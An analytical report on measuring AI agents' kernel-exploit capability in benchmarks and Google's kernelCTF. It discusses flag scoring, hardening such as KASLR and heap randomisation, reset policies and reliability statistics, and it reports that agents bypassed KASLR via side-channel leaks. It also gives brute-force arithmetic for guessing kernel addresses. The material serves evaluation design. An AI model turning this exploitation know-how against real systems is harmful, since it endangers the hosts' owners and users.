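At the lower levels, an attacker who can only read a few bytes past an object has no obvious way to fetch a secret string. Google therefore offers a host with KASAN, the Linux kernel's memory-error detector, switched on, and the host releases the flag if the attacker triggers a KASAN report. The flag then shows that the host detected a report, and the attacker doesn't need access to where the flag is stored.

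Google's reward levels reflect harm as well as skill. Crashing the host earns twice as much as a relative read, although a crash gives the attacker no information or control. The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape* points out, about another KVM flaw, that a customer who rents one virtual machine on a cloud server could crash the host and take down every other customer's machine. In kernelCTF, crashing the guest earns nothing because it only breaks the attacker's own copy.

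Because kvmCTF has six flags, knowing that an exploit succeeded there isn't enough to tell which flag the entrant captured. According to a report in Openwall (2026), somebody successfully used Januscape, a use-after-free in KVM that lets a guest escape to the host, in kvmCTF before there was a patch. "Successfully" could refer to any row of the table. In kernelCTF, it always means that the entrant read the one flag.

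### What a single flag leaves out

Checking for a flag is simple, but it scores all failures the same. An agent that can read and write any address in the kernel but doesn't escape the sandbox in time scores zero, and so does an agent whose program never compiles. The first is probably a few hours of expert work away from a complete exploit. Wang and colleagues list the lack of credit for memory reads and writes, or for other partial progress, among ExploitGym's limitations.

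Lee and Brumley measured how much a pass-or-fail score can leave out. ExploitBench has 16 flags, which run from reaching the faulty code, through crashes and limited memory access, to full code execution. They gave nine models three runs on each of the 41 V8 bugs and counted a flag if any run captured it. Eight of the models never achieved code execution in the main experiment, so a single flag for code execution would have given them all the same score. Of these eight, Gemini 3.1 Pro could manipulate memory inside V8's sandbox on 16 bugs, GPT-5.5 on 13, Claude Opus 4.7 on 12, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 and GLM 5.1 on 3. The other three could not do so on any. The ninth model, Claude Mythos Preview, could manipulate memory inside the sandbox on 35 bugs and went on to achieve code execution on 18.

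Kernel tests show something similar to the V8 result. Given an input that triggers the bug and two hours per task, Claude Opus 4.6 solved one of ExploitGym's 193 kernel tasks. It solved 23 of 25 Linux tasks in KEX-bench, where it also started from existing code that triggers the bug. The benchmarks use different bugs and tools, and some of ExploitGym's bugs may be impossible to exploit, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the missing steps. But it does suggest that a model can be quite good at the middle steps of an exploit and still score near zero when only the flag counts.

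A single flag still has advantages, because crediting intermediate steps requires someone to decide which ones count, and a good exploit may skip them. Nebusec's exploit went almost directly from the bug to control over what the kernel executed, without first building a general way to read and write memory. Lee and Brumley account for skipped steps by ending a run as soon as the agent achieves code execution and treating the lesser abilities as implied.

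Partial scores can also overstate what an agent can do. In ExploitBench, an ability counts for the whole run once the agent has shown it, even if later versions of the exploit no longer have it. An agent can therefore earn credit for reading memory with one program and writing it with another, without ever combining the two. To capture a kernelCTF-style flag, a single exploit has to get every step right on one running machine.

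Graded tests usually need changes to the target. KEX-bench adds its own module to the Linux kernel, ExploitBench builds its checks into V8, and KASAN changes how the kernel lays out and handles memory. An exploit that works on the modified system might fail on the original. A designer who puts a single flag on a separate disk can leave the kernel as its users run it.

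## How the target's hardening changes what a flag means

Linux users choose a kernel version, leave out parts they don't need and turn defences on or off, and these choices can make the same bug easy, hard or impossible to exploit. A flag looks the same whether the machine it came from was lightly or well defended.

CVE-2026-23111 is a one-character mistake in nf_tables, part of the kernel's packet-filtering code. According to The Hacker News' *One-Character Linux Kernel Flaw Enables Local Root Access, Exploits Now Public* (2026), an ordinary user could exploit it to become root and break out of a container. The attacker needed a system that had nf_tables and let ordinary users create user namespaces, which is a common combination. On a machine that lacks either one, the exploit fails, and a benchmark would record a failure for an agent whose exploit works elsewhere.

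### kernelCTF's three targets

Google offers kernelCTF entrants three targets, which differ in kernel version, available features and defences.

The LTS target runs the latest long-term-support kernel, which the kernel's developers keep fixing for years. Google installs a newer build every two to four weeks on average and pays only the first entrant to break each one, so entrants have to work quickly with recent bugs. Google has turned off io_uring, which had become the most popular way to attack the kernel under the older scheme, and planned to turn off nf_tables with the move to version 6.6.

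The COS target runs Container-Optimized OS, the Linux system behind Google's commercial Kubernetes service. Google keeps the production settings, apart from changes its test infrastructure needs, so a COS flag is direct evidence about a configuration that Google's customers use. Both io_uring and nf_tables are left on. The stored copy of the rules lists two versions, with kernels 5.10 and 5.15, and Google pays the same whether an entrant breaks one or both.

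The mitigation target has Google's experimental defences. Google updates it far less often than the LTS target, and in the stored rules it is still on kernel 6.1.55. Entrants therefore have a growing stock of published bugs to choose from and can spend their effort on the defences. When Google introduced the mitigations under its older scheme, SC Media's *Google ups Linux kernel vulnerability bounties* listed what they were meant to stop:

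- writes past the end of an object in the kernel's heap
- attacks that reuse freed memory for a different kind of object
- corruption of the kernel's list of free memory slots
- misuse of objects whose size an attacker can choose

To earn the reward on the mitigation target, an entrant must submit a genuine flag and the exploit must clearly bypass the defences. For example, if a mitigation works against use-after-frees but not against buffer overflows, in which the kernel writes past the end of a piece of memory, an entrant can't win with a buffer overflow. Google has to examine the exploit to tell whether it bypassed the defences.

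A team can use one bug to get a flag on every target. The KAIST team did so with a 1-day, and the Telegram digest *Exploiting the CVE-2025-21756 1-day vulnerability* mentions that a team called Crusaders of Rust did so with a 0-day and earned $82,000. Google's submission format still has a separate exploit folder for each target, probably because an exploit for one build rarely runs unchanged on another.

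### What Google pays for each flag

The amounts below come from the copy of the rules stored in April 2026, whose text is mostly older.

| Target | What the entrant achieves | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| LTS | Any eligible exploit | $21,337 |
| LTS | The exploit doesn't use unprivileged user namespaces | $20,000 more |
| LTS | The bug is a 0-day | $20,000 more |
| COS | The exploit uses neither user namespaces nor io_uring | $21,000 |
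| COS | The exploit uses user namespaces or io_uring | $10,500 |

With a further $10,000 for stability, an LTS exploit can earn at most $71,337. The LTS bonuses don't apply on COS.

An exploit that doesn't use user namespaces earns nearly twice the basic LTS reward. On COS, one that also avoids io_uring earns exactly twice as much. Such an exploit works on systems that deny namespaces to ordinary users, and whoever writes it has much less kernel code to search for a usable bug.

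The stored rules list no amount for the mitigation target. According to Packet Storm's *Google wants to make Linux kernel flaws harder to exploit*, the older scheme paid $21,000 for it. Google's *Learnings from kCTF VRP's 42 Linux kernel exploits submissions* (2023) gives the maximum for a single kernelCTF submission as $133,337. If that maximum still applied, the full LTS and COS rewards left $41,000 for the mitigation target and for new exploitation techniques, which Google rewards separately.

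Google has since moved the LTS target to newer kernels. Maar's *From KernelSnitch to Practical msg_msg/pipe_buffer Heap KASLR Leaks* lists builds with versions 6.1.81, 6.6.98 and 6.12.77. The reward rates seem to have lasted longer. Nebusec's April 2026 reward matches the lower COS rate. In July 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Nebula Security had received $92,337 for exploiting a kernel bug called GhostLock, which equals the maximum LTS reward plus the higher COS rate. Other combinations might produce the same total, but the match suggests that Google had not changed either amount.

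On 1 October 2026 Google paused its bounty for bugs in its open-source software until at least early 2027, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). The announcement covered only that programme, and Google encouraged researchers to submit to its others in the meantime.

The rewards are only a rough measure of difficulty, because Google pays for what it wants to learn. The 0-day bonus, for instance, rewards finding an unknown bug and is little guide to how difficult the exploit itself was. Google also changes its rewards as circumstances change. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that some payouts in Google's Chrome and Android programmes might fall, at a time when AI tools were producing a surge of bug reports.

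### Less kernel code within reach

A kernel bug is useful to an attacker only if an unprivileged program can make the kernel run the faulty code. Lee's packet-scheduler exploit needed user namespaces and two optional kernel features, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If any of the three is missing, the attacker has to find another bug.

The best source of evidence on how well such restrictions work is *SoK*, a survey of kernel defences by Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026). They collected 121 public exploits from 2015 onwards and compared them with 51 defences. For each defence, they counted the exploits it applied to and how many of those could get past it.

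The 51 do not include limits on user namespaces. The closest equivalent is a setting that stops ordinary users from loading eBPF programs, which are small programs that the kernel checks and then runs. None of the nine exploits that depended on a malformed eBPF program could get past it.

A similar restriction denies ordinary users access to userfaultfd, a feature that lets attackers pause the kernel at a convenient moment, but 66 of 68 exploits could get past it. This is probably because attackers can replace userfaultfd with another tool, whereas blocking access to eBPF keeps them from reaching the bug itself.

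### An unpredictable kernel address

Many attackers take control by making the kernel run fragments of its own code in an order they choose. To do this, they need the fragments' addresses, which KASLR is supposed to hide. In the collection that Hu and colleagues studied, all 33 exploits of this kind could get past KASLR. Ordinary KASLR moves the main body of the kernel by a single offset, so one leaked address is usually enough to work out the rest.

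Attackers can also learn addresses through side channels, measurable effects such as timing differences. In *When Good Kernel Defenses Go Bad*, Maar, Giner and colleagues examined 127 kernel defences, including those used in kernelCTF. Enabling any one of three of these defences let an attacker locate important kernel objects, so an organiser who adds a defence may make the machine easier to exploit. Maar also tried a method for finding heap objects' addresses, testing it on nine systems, including three kernelCTF LTS builds.

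On kernelCTF itself, an entrant may not have to defeat KASLR. Google evidently accepts exploits that need it to supply the kernel's address, since the rules exclude them only from the stability bonus. A field in the submission's metadata records whether an exploit needs the address. Anyone who counts kernelCTF flags as evidence that attackers can bypass KASLR needs to check that field first.

### An unpredictable heap

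The kernel allocates memory for objects from the heap as it needs them. Objects of similar size share groups of slots called caches. To exploit a use-after-free, an attacker usually needs a new object to occupy the slot that the kernel freed too early, which is easier when the kernel assigns slots predictably.

Linux can assign the slots in a random order, but 66 of 68 exploits could get past this defence. Attackers can create and free many objects until the order hardly matters.

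Google's mitigation target uses a stronger form of randomisation. The kernel keeps several copies of each cache and, at each boot, randomly assigns each place in its code that requests memory to one of them. The attacker's object and the freed one are therefore likely to be in different caches. Only 19 of the same 68 exploits could get past this. An exploit can still succeed by luck, so Google also requires at least 70% reliability on this target.

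The figure of 19 probably overstates how well the defence works. Many of the exploits are older than the defence, so their developers had no reason to work around it. A skilled attacker who knew about it might have chosen another method, such as moving memory between caches. Linux also has a defence against that method, which shuffles the order of free memory pages, but 19 of the 22 exploits that used the method could get past the shuffling.

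Hu and colleagues recommend isolation and permission checks over randomisation where developers have a choice. Their evidence mostly supports this: 20 of the 51 defences could not be bypassed by any exploit in the collection, which they credit mainly to isolation and permission checks. But they also rate some defences as effective when no exploit in the collection had faced them, and the evidence for those is much weaker than for a defence that stopped nine exploits out of nine.

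### ExploitGym with its defences on

Wang and colleagues ran their main kernel experiment with KASLR off and user namespaces available to the agent. They then turned KASLR on and restricted user namespaces at the same time, and repeated the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Kernel tasks solved at first | Solved again with both defences on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 |
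| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0 |

The other three models had not solved any kernel tasks, so there was nothing to repeat.

The re-run shows that at least two of these agents could exploit several real kernel bugs on a machine with both defences on, within two hours per task. In some cases, agents got around KASLR through side-channel leaks. GPT-5.5's eight successes are a minimum for all 193 tasks under these conditions, because the remaining 171 could only have added to that total.

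It is much harder to say how much of the drop the defences caused. Each agent had only one attempt per task in the main experiment, and an agent that solves a task once may fail the next time by chance. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, and solves about 20 in the first run. If the researchers repeat only those 20 without changing anything, it solves about 10, and its score appears to have halved. It would also have solved about 10 of the 20 tasks it failed at first, but the researchers did not repeat those.

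The effect of chance may be smaller than in this example. To measure it, Wang and colleagues would have had to repeat the solved tasks with the defences still off. Without that comparison, the fall from 22 to 8 probably overstates the effect of the defences.

The results also don't show the separate effects of the two defences. If an agent failed because it couldn't find the kernel's address, a better agent might have succeeded. But restricting user namespaces may have made some bugs unreachable, and then no agent could have solved the task with the intended bug. Testing each defence on its own would show which one mattered more, and an expert could check which bugs remained reachable.

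The figures are also weak evidence of which model copes better with hardening. GPT-5.5 repeated 36% of its successes and Claude Mythos Preview 25%, but one more success would have raised Mythos Preview to 33%. The two models also started with different sets of solved tasks. GPT-5.4 repeated all of its successes, but it had only one task to repeat.

Wang and colleagues add up the last column and report that agents still succeeded on 12 kernel tasks. That total counts each model's successes separately, so there may be fewer than 12 different tasks. By the same count, a third of the kernel successes survived, compared with 23% for V8 and 15% for userspace programs. These rates don't show that kernel defences are the weakest, because each group of tasks had its own defences and its own selection of solved bugs.

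KASLR and user namespaces are the only kernel defences that ExploitGym switches on and off. Even with both settings on, its kernel tasks are not equivalent to kernelCTF's LTS target. For example, an exploit that depends on io_uring could succeed if the task's kernel includes it, but would fail on Google's machine, where io_uring is unavailable.

### What a report of flag counts has to state

A reader can interpret a number of captured flags only with some facts about the machines:

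- The exact kernel build, and how far behind the latest fixes it was. h0mbre, in *Patch-Gapping the Google Container-Optimized OS for $0*, found a public patch for an exploitable use-after-free while Google's COS 105 target still had the bug. The LTS target turned out to have it too. An attacker can sometimes capture a flag on a supposedly current kernel just by reading patches quickly.
- Which optional parts of the kernel an unprivileged process could reach, in particular io_uring, nf_tables and eBPF.
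- Whether the contestant's own process could create user namespaces. A sandbox may prevent it even on a system that otherwise allows it.
- Whether KASLR was on, and whether the organiser gave the contestant the kernel's address anyway.
- Which heap defences were on, by name. "Default settings" is too vague. In June 2025, Hu and colleagues found between 17 and 38 hardening features enabled across ten popular Linux distributions. A variant of MX Linux had KASLR off, and only half of the distributions had the randomised caches that Google uses on its mitigation target.
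- The processor, and whether the kernel ran in a virtual machine. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Lee also found two exploitable flaws in the kernel's performance-monitoring code, which attackers could reach on physical Intel machines with a permissive setting. A test in a virtual machine might miss such bugs entirely.
- How many tasks the agent attempted under each combination of settings, including any that the researchers left out because it had failed them before.

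## Crashes, resets and repeated attempts

A failed kernel exploit often crashes the target VM, and the contestant cannot try again until the organiser supplies another. The number of attempts the organiser allows can decide the result. An exploit that works one time in twenty will probably fail on a single try but will almost certainly capture the flag within a hundred.

### Why failed exploits crash the machine

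When an ordinary program accesses memory it isn't allowed to use, the kernel kills the program and the rest of the machine keeps running. Nothing inside the VM can contain an error in the kernel in the same way. An exploit that overwrites the wrong part of kernel memory may damage a page table or the list of free memory, which the kernel needs for every process. The machine may then crash at once, or some seconds later when an unrelated program tries to allocate memory.

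Linux survives some of its own errors. If kernel code tries to use an invalid address, for example, the kernel usually logs an error report, kills the current process and keeps running. Programmers call this an oops. In a panic, the kernel stops the whole machine. An oops becomes a panic if the kernel cannot run without the process it would have to kill. Linaro (2025), an engineering company that tests Linux kernels, published the log of a crash in which the kernel tried to kill the idle task, which a processor runs when it has no other work.

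Organisers of kernel challenges can turn every oops into a panic, as Wild West Cybersecurity does in an example start-up script. A single wrong address then crashes the whole instance, whereas without this setting it might kill only a process, and the contestant could try another address on the same running kernel.

Attackers control only some of the conditions that an exploit depends on. Wang and colleagues point out that all processes share the kernel's heap, so other programs can disturb memory that the attacker has carefully arranged. Many kernel bugs are also races, in which two operations have to overlap at the right moment. In PT SWARM's *Kernel-hack-drill*, a researcher who exploited an especially difficult kernel bug complains about how much time goes into fragile vulnerabilities that can crash the system.

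A lost race is often harmless, though. The two operations don't overlap as needed, and the exploit can try again on the same instance. Calif credits one of its kernelCTF exploits to a willingness to combine unreliable steps and retry them when they fail. One attempt, meaning one run of the exploit against one instance, can therefore include thousands of smaller tries.

Suppose each try succeeds with chance *a*, crashes the kernel with chance *c*, and otherwise changes nothing. If the program keeps trying, the chance that it succeeds before it causes a crash is

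p = a / (a + c)

With *a* at 1 in 1,000 and *c* at 1 in 10,000, *p* is about 91%, although almost every try fails. If the organiser turns every oops into a panic and this raises *c* to 1 in 1,000, *p* drops to 50%, so this setting can change how often the same exploit captures the flag.

### What a reset restores and what it changes

A reset replaces a used or crashed instance with a freshly booted one. This clears all the damage in the old kernel's memory and anything the attacker had gained there, such as a process with root privileges.

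Wild West Cybersecurity's script uses a QEMU option that writes all disk changes to a temporary file, which QEMU deletes when it exits. But the script also makes the guest reboot one second after a panic, and QEMU normally keeps running during a guest reboot, so the changes survive. If an attacker altered a start-up file just before the kernel crashed, the altered file might take effect after the reboot, on a machine that is supposed to be fresh. Santilli's *Exit QEMU on panic* describes a simple remedy, which is to make QEMU exit whenever the guest tries to reboot. The organiser's server can then start a new virtual machine from the original disk.

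The organiser also has to decide whether each instance gets a new flag. If the flag stays the same, a contestant could assemble it from pieces. An exploit that reads eight characters before it crashes the kernel could collect a 40-character flag over five instances. With a new flag each time, the contestant has to read all of it on one instance. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether a reset changes the flag in ExploitGym.

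The kernel also picks new random addresses for itself at each boot. A boot log from netdev, the Linux networking developers' test system, shows that the kernel's location in physical memory is chosen separately from the virtual addresses its code uses. Exploits that redirect the kernel's code mostly need the virtual addresses. The kernel's panic log often includes them, as Linaro's does, but they are of no use against the next instance. The heap also differs a little from boot to boot because programs start at slightly different moments and, if the organiser has turned on heap randomisation, the kernel makes new random choices there.

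An organiser can make resets faster by restoring a saved copy of a running QEMU virtual machine instead of booting a new one. The saved copy includes memory, so every restored machine has the same kernel addresses and almost the same heap. An attacker who learns an address on one machine can use it on all the others, so KASLR gives hardly any protection after the first leak.

The attacker keeps everything stored outside the instance. In ExploitGym, the agent's notes and source code are in its own container, which a kernel crash on the target doesn't affect. The agent also keeps what it learned, although Wang and colleagues warn that a kernel crash provides very little information. The agent might know only that the connection dropped.

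For this reason, kernelCTF entrants make most of their failed attempts on a local copy. ExploitGym's agents may be able to do the same. They receive the kernel image and a launch script, and they can install standard Ubuntu packages, so an agent could probably boot a practice copy in its container, though it would run slowly. Limiting resets of the official target does not limit this kind of practice.

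### The chance of at least one flag

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt captures the flag, and let *k* be the number of attempts. A single attempt fails with chance 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one flag is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An exploit with *p* = 0.05 has a 95% chance of getting at least one flag in 60 attempts. On average, it needs 20 attempts (1/*p*) to get the first flag.

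| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 60 attempts | 1,440 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 512 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 11% | 94% |

An exploit that succeeds on 5% of attempts will nearly always have produced a flag after 60 attempts, as will one that succeeds on 50%. A captured flag is therefore weak evidence of how reliable an exploit is, unless the organiser also reports how many attempts it took.

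The formula holds only if *p* stays the same and the attempts are independent. If a contestant fixes a mistake after every crash, *p* rises and the contestant will do better than the formula predicts. Attempts on copies of one saved machine are not independent, since an exploit that fails because of an unlucky heap layout may fail on every copy.

Using an average success rate over many tasks causes a more serious error. Suppose an agent writes exploits for 100 bugs. On 50 of them the exploit works 10% of the time, and on the other 50 it can never work, perhaps because the agent misunderstood the bug. The average chance per attempt is 5%, so with 60 attempts per bug the formula predicts about 95 flags. The agent would get about 50, all from the first group. Estimating how many flags more retries would add therefore requires knowing how *p* varies from task to task, not just its average.

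### Guessing the kernel's address

An attacker who cannot leak the kernel's address can still get past KASLR by building one possible address into the exploit and retrying until the kernel happens to load there.

How long this takes depends on the number of possible addresses. In Linaro's log, the range for the kernel on a PC processor is exactly 1 GiB (1,024 MiB). Linux normally moves the kernel in steps of 2 MiB on 64-bit PCs, so this range has room for 512 steps. The offset in the log is exactly 151 steps, which is consistent with that step size.

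The real number of positions is a little lower than 512, because the kernel doesn't use the first 16 MiB of the range and must fit entirely before the end. The kernel in netdev's log needs 116 MiB, which leaves 447 possible starting positions. A smaller kernel has more. Using 512 slightly overstates the defender's protection, but it makes a convenient example.

Assume that all 512 positions are equally likely, that an attempt takes five seconds including the boot, and that the exploit always works if the address is right. The five seconds are an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic and do not come from any measurement of ExploitGym or kernelCTF. Two hours then have room for 7,200 / 5 = 1,440 attempts, and the chance of a flag is

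1 − (511/512)^1,440 ≈ 94%

With 447 positions, the figure would be 96%. An AI agent could write a short program that connects, runs the exploit and repeats, so it would not have to think about each attempt.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If an attempt takes 30 seconds, the agent can make only 240 in two hours, and its chance of success falls to 37%. If the agent needs the first 90 minutes to write the exploit, it has time for 360 attempts and about a 51% chance of success. An exploit that works only half the time even with the right address would succeed in 76% of two-hour sessions. An agent that could attack ten instances at once would be almost certain to succeed.

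Because the kernel's position is randomised at every boot, a wrong guess doesn't rule anything out for the next attempt, and the attacker may as well guess the same position every time. If the organiser restored the machine from a saved state, the position would stay the same and the attacker could rule out each wrong guess. Trying all 512 positions at five seconds each would take about 43 minutes, and the attacker would on average find the right one in half that time.

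Google evidently expects some kernelCTF exploits to find the kernel's address by brute force, trying possibilities until one works. It asks entrants to state in their write-ups whether the exploit does this or needs a separate leak of the address. In ExploitGym's userspace tasks, Wang and colleagues saw agents get past address randomisation partly by brute-forcing the low bits of an address. They don't report any agent doing this against KASLR, the kernel's address randomisation. The agents that got past KASLR used side-channel leaks or changed certain text strings in kernel memory.

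### The race for the first flag

Under Google's stored kernelCTF rules, one captured flag counts as proof of exploitation, however many attempts failed before it. The rules set no limit on connections, failed attempts or the time an entrant spends on the server. They also omit a puzzle that entrants had to solve in May 2025 before they got a virtual machine, so the server may have other limits that the rules leave out. The 90% and 70% reliability requirements apply later, when Google checks the submitted exploit.

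For most entrants, the main limit on retries is that Google pays only for the first flag from each LTS kernel version, so an entrant with a finished exploit wants to be first in line when a new version opens. In May 2025, the Crusaders of Rust, the team that beat all three targets with one 0-day, wrote a faster solver for the entry puzzle so that they would get their virtual machine, and then the flag, before anyone else.

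The server sends each visitor a proof of work, a puzzle that takes a computer some time to solve but is quick to check. This is meant to stop people from flooding the server with connections. In a race, every entrant has to solve the same puzzle before running an exploit, so a faster solver gives a team a head start.

The head start was worth a lot of money. Under the older rules, a reliable 0-day exploit on the LTS target earned $51,337 even if it needed user namespaces. Google pays only for the first flag from each COS version, unless the entrant's COS flag is part of a valid 0-day submission for LTS. Winning the LTS race therefore also protected the team's reward on COS. A team that lost would have to wait for the next kernel version, and somebody else might report its bug in the meantime.

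The exploit was also well suited to a race. According to *An RbTree Family Drama* (2025), the abstract of the team's Hexacon talk, the bug at first only sent the kernel into an infinite loop. The team turned this into a use-after-free and then into an exploit that they call reliable.

In a race for the first flag, a failed attempt can lose the race even if the rules allow unlimited attempts. In an invented example, Team A has an exploit that works 90% of the time and takes ten seconds per attempt, from connection to flag. Team B's exploit works half the time and takes six seconds. With no rival, either team would have its flag within a minute or so. Against each other, Team B wins about 54% of the races, because half the time it has the flag before Team A finishes its first attempt. Its retries add only about four percentage points. Coming first in such a race is therefore partly a measure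 of speed, not just reliability.

An entrant might try to get around this by running the exploit on several connections at once. Three simultaneous attempts with Team B's exploit would have an 88% chance of getting at least one flag after six seconds. The stored rules do not forbid simultaneous attempts, but an entry puzzle makes them harder because the entrant has to solve one for each connection.

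The competition can also be slower. When h0mbre used a published patch to attack Google's COS 105 target, nobody had yet claimed the reward for that version. Google announced a new release shortly after he began investigating the bug. Luckily, the new version still had the bug, or he would have had to start again with a different one.

### Choosing a retry policy

Agents in a benchmark don't compete with rivals for the same reward, so the designer has to decide how many attempts to allow. ExploitGym's agents can ask a controller, a separate server that manages the target, to reset the target to a clean state. Wang and colleagues describe no limit on resets other than the two hours each agent has per task. They list the single attempt per task as a limitation, but by "attempt" they mean one two-hour session, in which the agent can run its exploit many times.

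The policy affects some exploits more than others. The table below assumes a two-hour session, an exploit that is ready at the start, and two minutes per attempt.

| Policy | Attempts that fit | Exploit that works 90% of the time | Exploit that works 5% of the time | KASLR guess (1 in 512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited resets | 60 | over 99.9% | 95% | 11% |
| Each reset costs eight extra minutes | 12 | over 99.9% | 46% | 2% |
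| Three attempts | 3 | 99.9% | 14% | 0.6% |
| One attempt | 1 | 90% | 5% | 0.2% |

A test with unlimited resets measures whether the agent can break into the machine at all in the time available. This is useful if the concern is an attacker with many possible victims. Someone who runs an exploit that works 5% of the time against 60 similar servers can expect to take over three of them, and may not care that the others crash. Unlimited resets are less realistic for an attack on one important server, whose administrator would probably notice after the first few crashes.

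Unlimited resets also make the score depend on how fast the target boots, so two laboratories could run the same agent on the same tasks and get different results because one has faster servers. Session length matters too, because a longer session allows more attempts. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Claude Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well after the second hour, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost none after the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview could have used the extra hours to analyse the bugs or to run its exploits more often, and the published curves do not separate the two.

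A fixed number of attempts removes the advantage of a fast server. The agent has to judge when its exploit is good enough to risk an attempt, as a careful attacker would. The designer has to define what uses up an attempt. If every connection counts, an agent that only inspects the target uses up an attempt, just like one that crashes it. If only crashes count, the server needs a reliable way to detect them, and QEMU's exit status may not be enough. Santilli found that QEMU reported no failure when it exited after a panic, so he searches the guest's log for panic messages.

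Another option is to add a time penalty to each reset. An agent can still retry, but it has to weigh another attempt against several minutes of work on the exploit. A designer can deduct the minutes from the agent's remaining time, so every agent loses the same amount. A designer can also require a proof of work, but agents with better hardware finish it sooner. *Feedback*, a write-up of a 2026 contest task, describes a server that requires a proof of work before it gives the player a shell in the target VM. The puzzle takes about 4.3 billion calculations on average, which would take about 86 seconds on a computer that does 50 million a second and less than nine seconds on one ten times as fast. Adding 86 seconds to each five-second attempt in the KASLR example would leave time for only 79 guesses in two hours and cut the chance of success from 94% to 14%.

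In kvmCTF, which runs on physical servers, Google shares scarce machines differently, with entrants reserving a time slot and receiving a key for it. Google probably does this because an exploit may crash the physical host, which takes longer to restart than a virtual machine.

A test that allows only one attempt favours agents that prepare well and write dependable exploits. It resembles an attack in which a crash would give the attacker away. It is also the harshest option for an agent that has had no practice copy, since the agent never sees how the real target reacts. The result for any one task is partly luck, because an exploit that works 90% of the time still fails one test in ten, and one that works 5% of the time passes one in twenty. Over 193 tasks some of this luck evens out, but a reader still can't tell which passes were lucky.

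Unlimited resets within a time limit are a reasonable choice for a benchmark of what agents can do, provided the designer also records the attempts. Wang and colleagues report the time, the number of model calls and, for most models, the cost, but not how many resets the agents requested or how often an exploit ran before it captured the flag. With those numbers, a reader could tell whether an exploit worked on the first attempt or only after many.

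Even with a complete log, the designer could only roughly estimate how the agents would have done under a stricter policy. An agent that can reset the target without penalty has good reason to run half-finished code to see what happens, so its early crashes are weak evidence of how reliable its final exploit is. To find out how often the finished exploit works, the designer has to run it again, unchanged, on fresh instances.

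## Reliability: how often the exploit must work

Google doesn't measure how often a kernelCTF exploit works until the entrant has captured a flag and submitted the finished code to the public GitHub repository. An automated job there, exploit_repro, then runs the exploit repeatedly and reports the percentage of runs that obtained the flag.

In March 2026 a kernelCTF reviewer told pjwhatforlunch (2026), in *Add kernelCTF CVE-2026-23274_cos*, that an exploit had to work in this job before Google could pay the first half of the reward. Entrants often revise their code to pass the job, so the exploit whose success rate is measured may differ slightly from the one that captured the flag.

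### The 90% and 70% thresholds

On the LTS target, Google pays a stability bonus of $10,000 if at least 90% of the runs obtain the flag. A less reliable exploit still earns the basic reward. Google gives the bonus automatically for valid flags submitted before 8 September 2023, so a bonus from the programme's first three months does not show that an exploit was reliable.

An exploit can't earn the bonus if the job has to supply the kernel's address, because the measured success rate would then leave out finding the address, which may be the least reliable step. An exploit that finds the address half the time, and works 95% of the time once it has it, will succeed in about 48% of real attacks.

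An entry on the mitigation target must meet a 70% reliability threshold to be eligible, because an exploit can get past the randomised heap caches by luck. According to Calif, there are 16 of these caches for each object size.

Suppose an exploit needs two objects from different parts of the kernel to share a cache, which happens on about one boot in 16 if the exploit does nothing to get around the defence. An entrant who can use as many fresh instances as they like would have a 92% chance of capturing at least one flag in 40 attempts, and that flag would look the same as one from an exploit that had beaten the defence. If the entrant needed seven flags in ten runs, the same exploit would pass less than one in two million of these ten-run tests.

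The 70% rule comes from the older edition of Google's rules. Google has since opened mitigation targets with kernels 6.6 and 6.12 and may have changed the threshold.

The same edition sets no minimum for COS. In March 2026, however, Quang Le, who wrote Calif's exploit, said that a COS entry needs "10% stability". He was posting as quanggle97 in the GitHub thread for his submission, *Add kernelCTF CVE-2025-38617_mitigation_cos*. Google may have added a rule, or he may have been describing what reviewers accept in practice.

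### What ten runs can show

Google's rules don't state how many times one job runs the exploit, but ten is a reasonable guess. The 90% and 70% thresholds would then be nine and seven flags, and Le's 10% would be one. The calculations below assume ten independent runs.

Let *p* be the exploit's true reliability, meaning the share of flags it would get over a very large number of runs. The chance of at least nine flags in ten runs is

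10 × p^9 × (1 − p) + p^10

The first term is the probability of exactly nine flags, where any one of the ten runs may be the failure, and the second is the probability of all ten. An exploit that works 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8) still has a 38% chance of earning the bonus, and one that works 90% of the time has a 74% chance.

Google also allows a "sane amount of re-runs if needed", probably because a job can fail for reasons unrelated to the exploit, such as a slow server. An entrant needs a re-run only after a bad result, so re-runs can only raise the chance of passing. If an entrant may run three jobs and keep the best, that chance is 1 − (1 − P)^3, where *P* is the chance of passing one job.

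| True reliability | One job, 9 of 10 flags | Best of three jobs | Three jobs added together, 27 of 30 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 38% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 38% | 76% | 12% |
| 90% | 74% | 98% | 65% |
| 95% | 91% | over 99.9% | 94% |

The last two columns use the same thirty runs. An exploit that works 80% of the time usually gets the bonus when only the best job counts, but rarely when all thirty runs count. One that works 95% of the time nearly always passes either way. Google could keep its re-runs and make the test much stricter by adding the results together.

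Nine flags in ten attempts also leave an exploit's true reliability uncertain, with the usual 95% confidence interval running from about 55% to 99.7%. The bonus is reasonable evidence that an exploit works more often than one time in twenty, but it is not a sound basis for ranking two exploits that both passed.

The 70% threshold is just as imprecise for exploits with success rates near it. An exploit that works half the time would get seven or more flags in 17% of jobs, or in 43% of cases if the best of three jobs counted. This matters less, since the rule mainly has to exclude exploits that succeed only when the heap happens to be arranged favourably.

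### A disputed 100%

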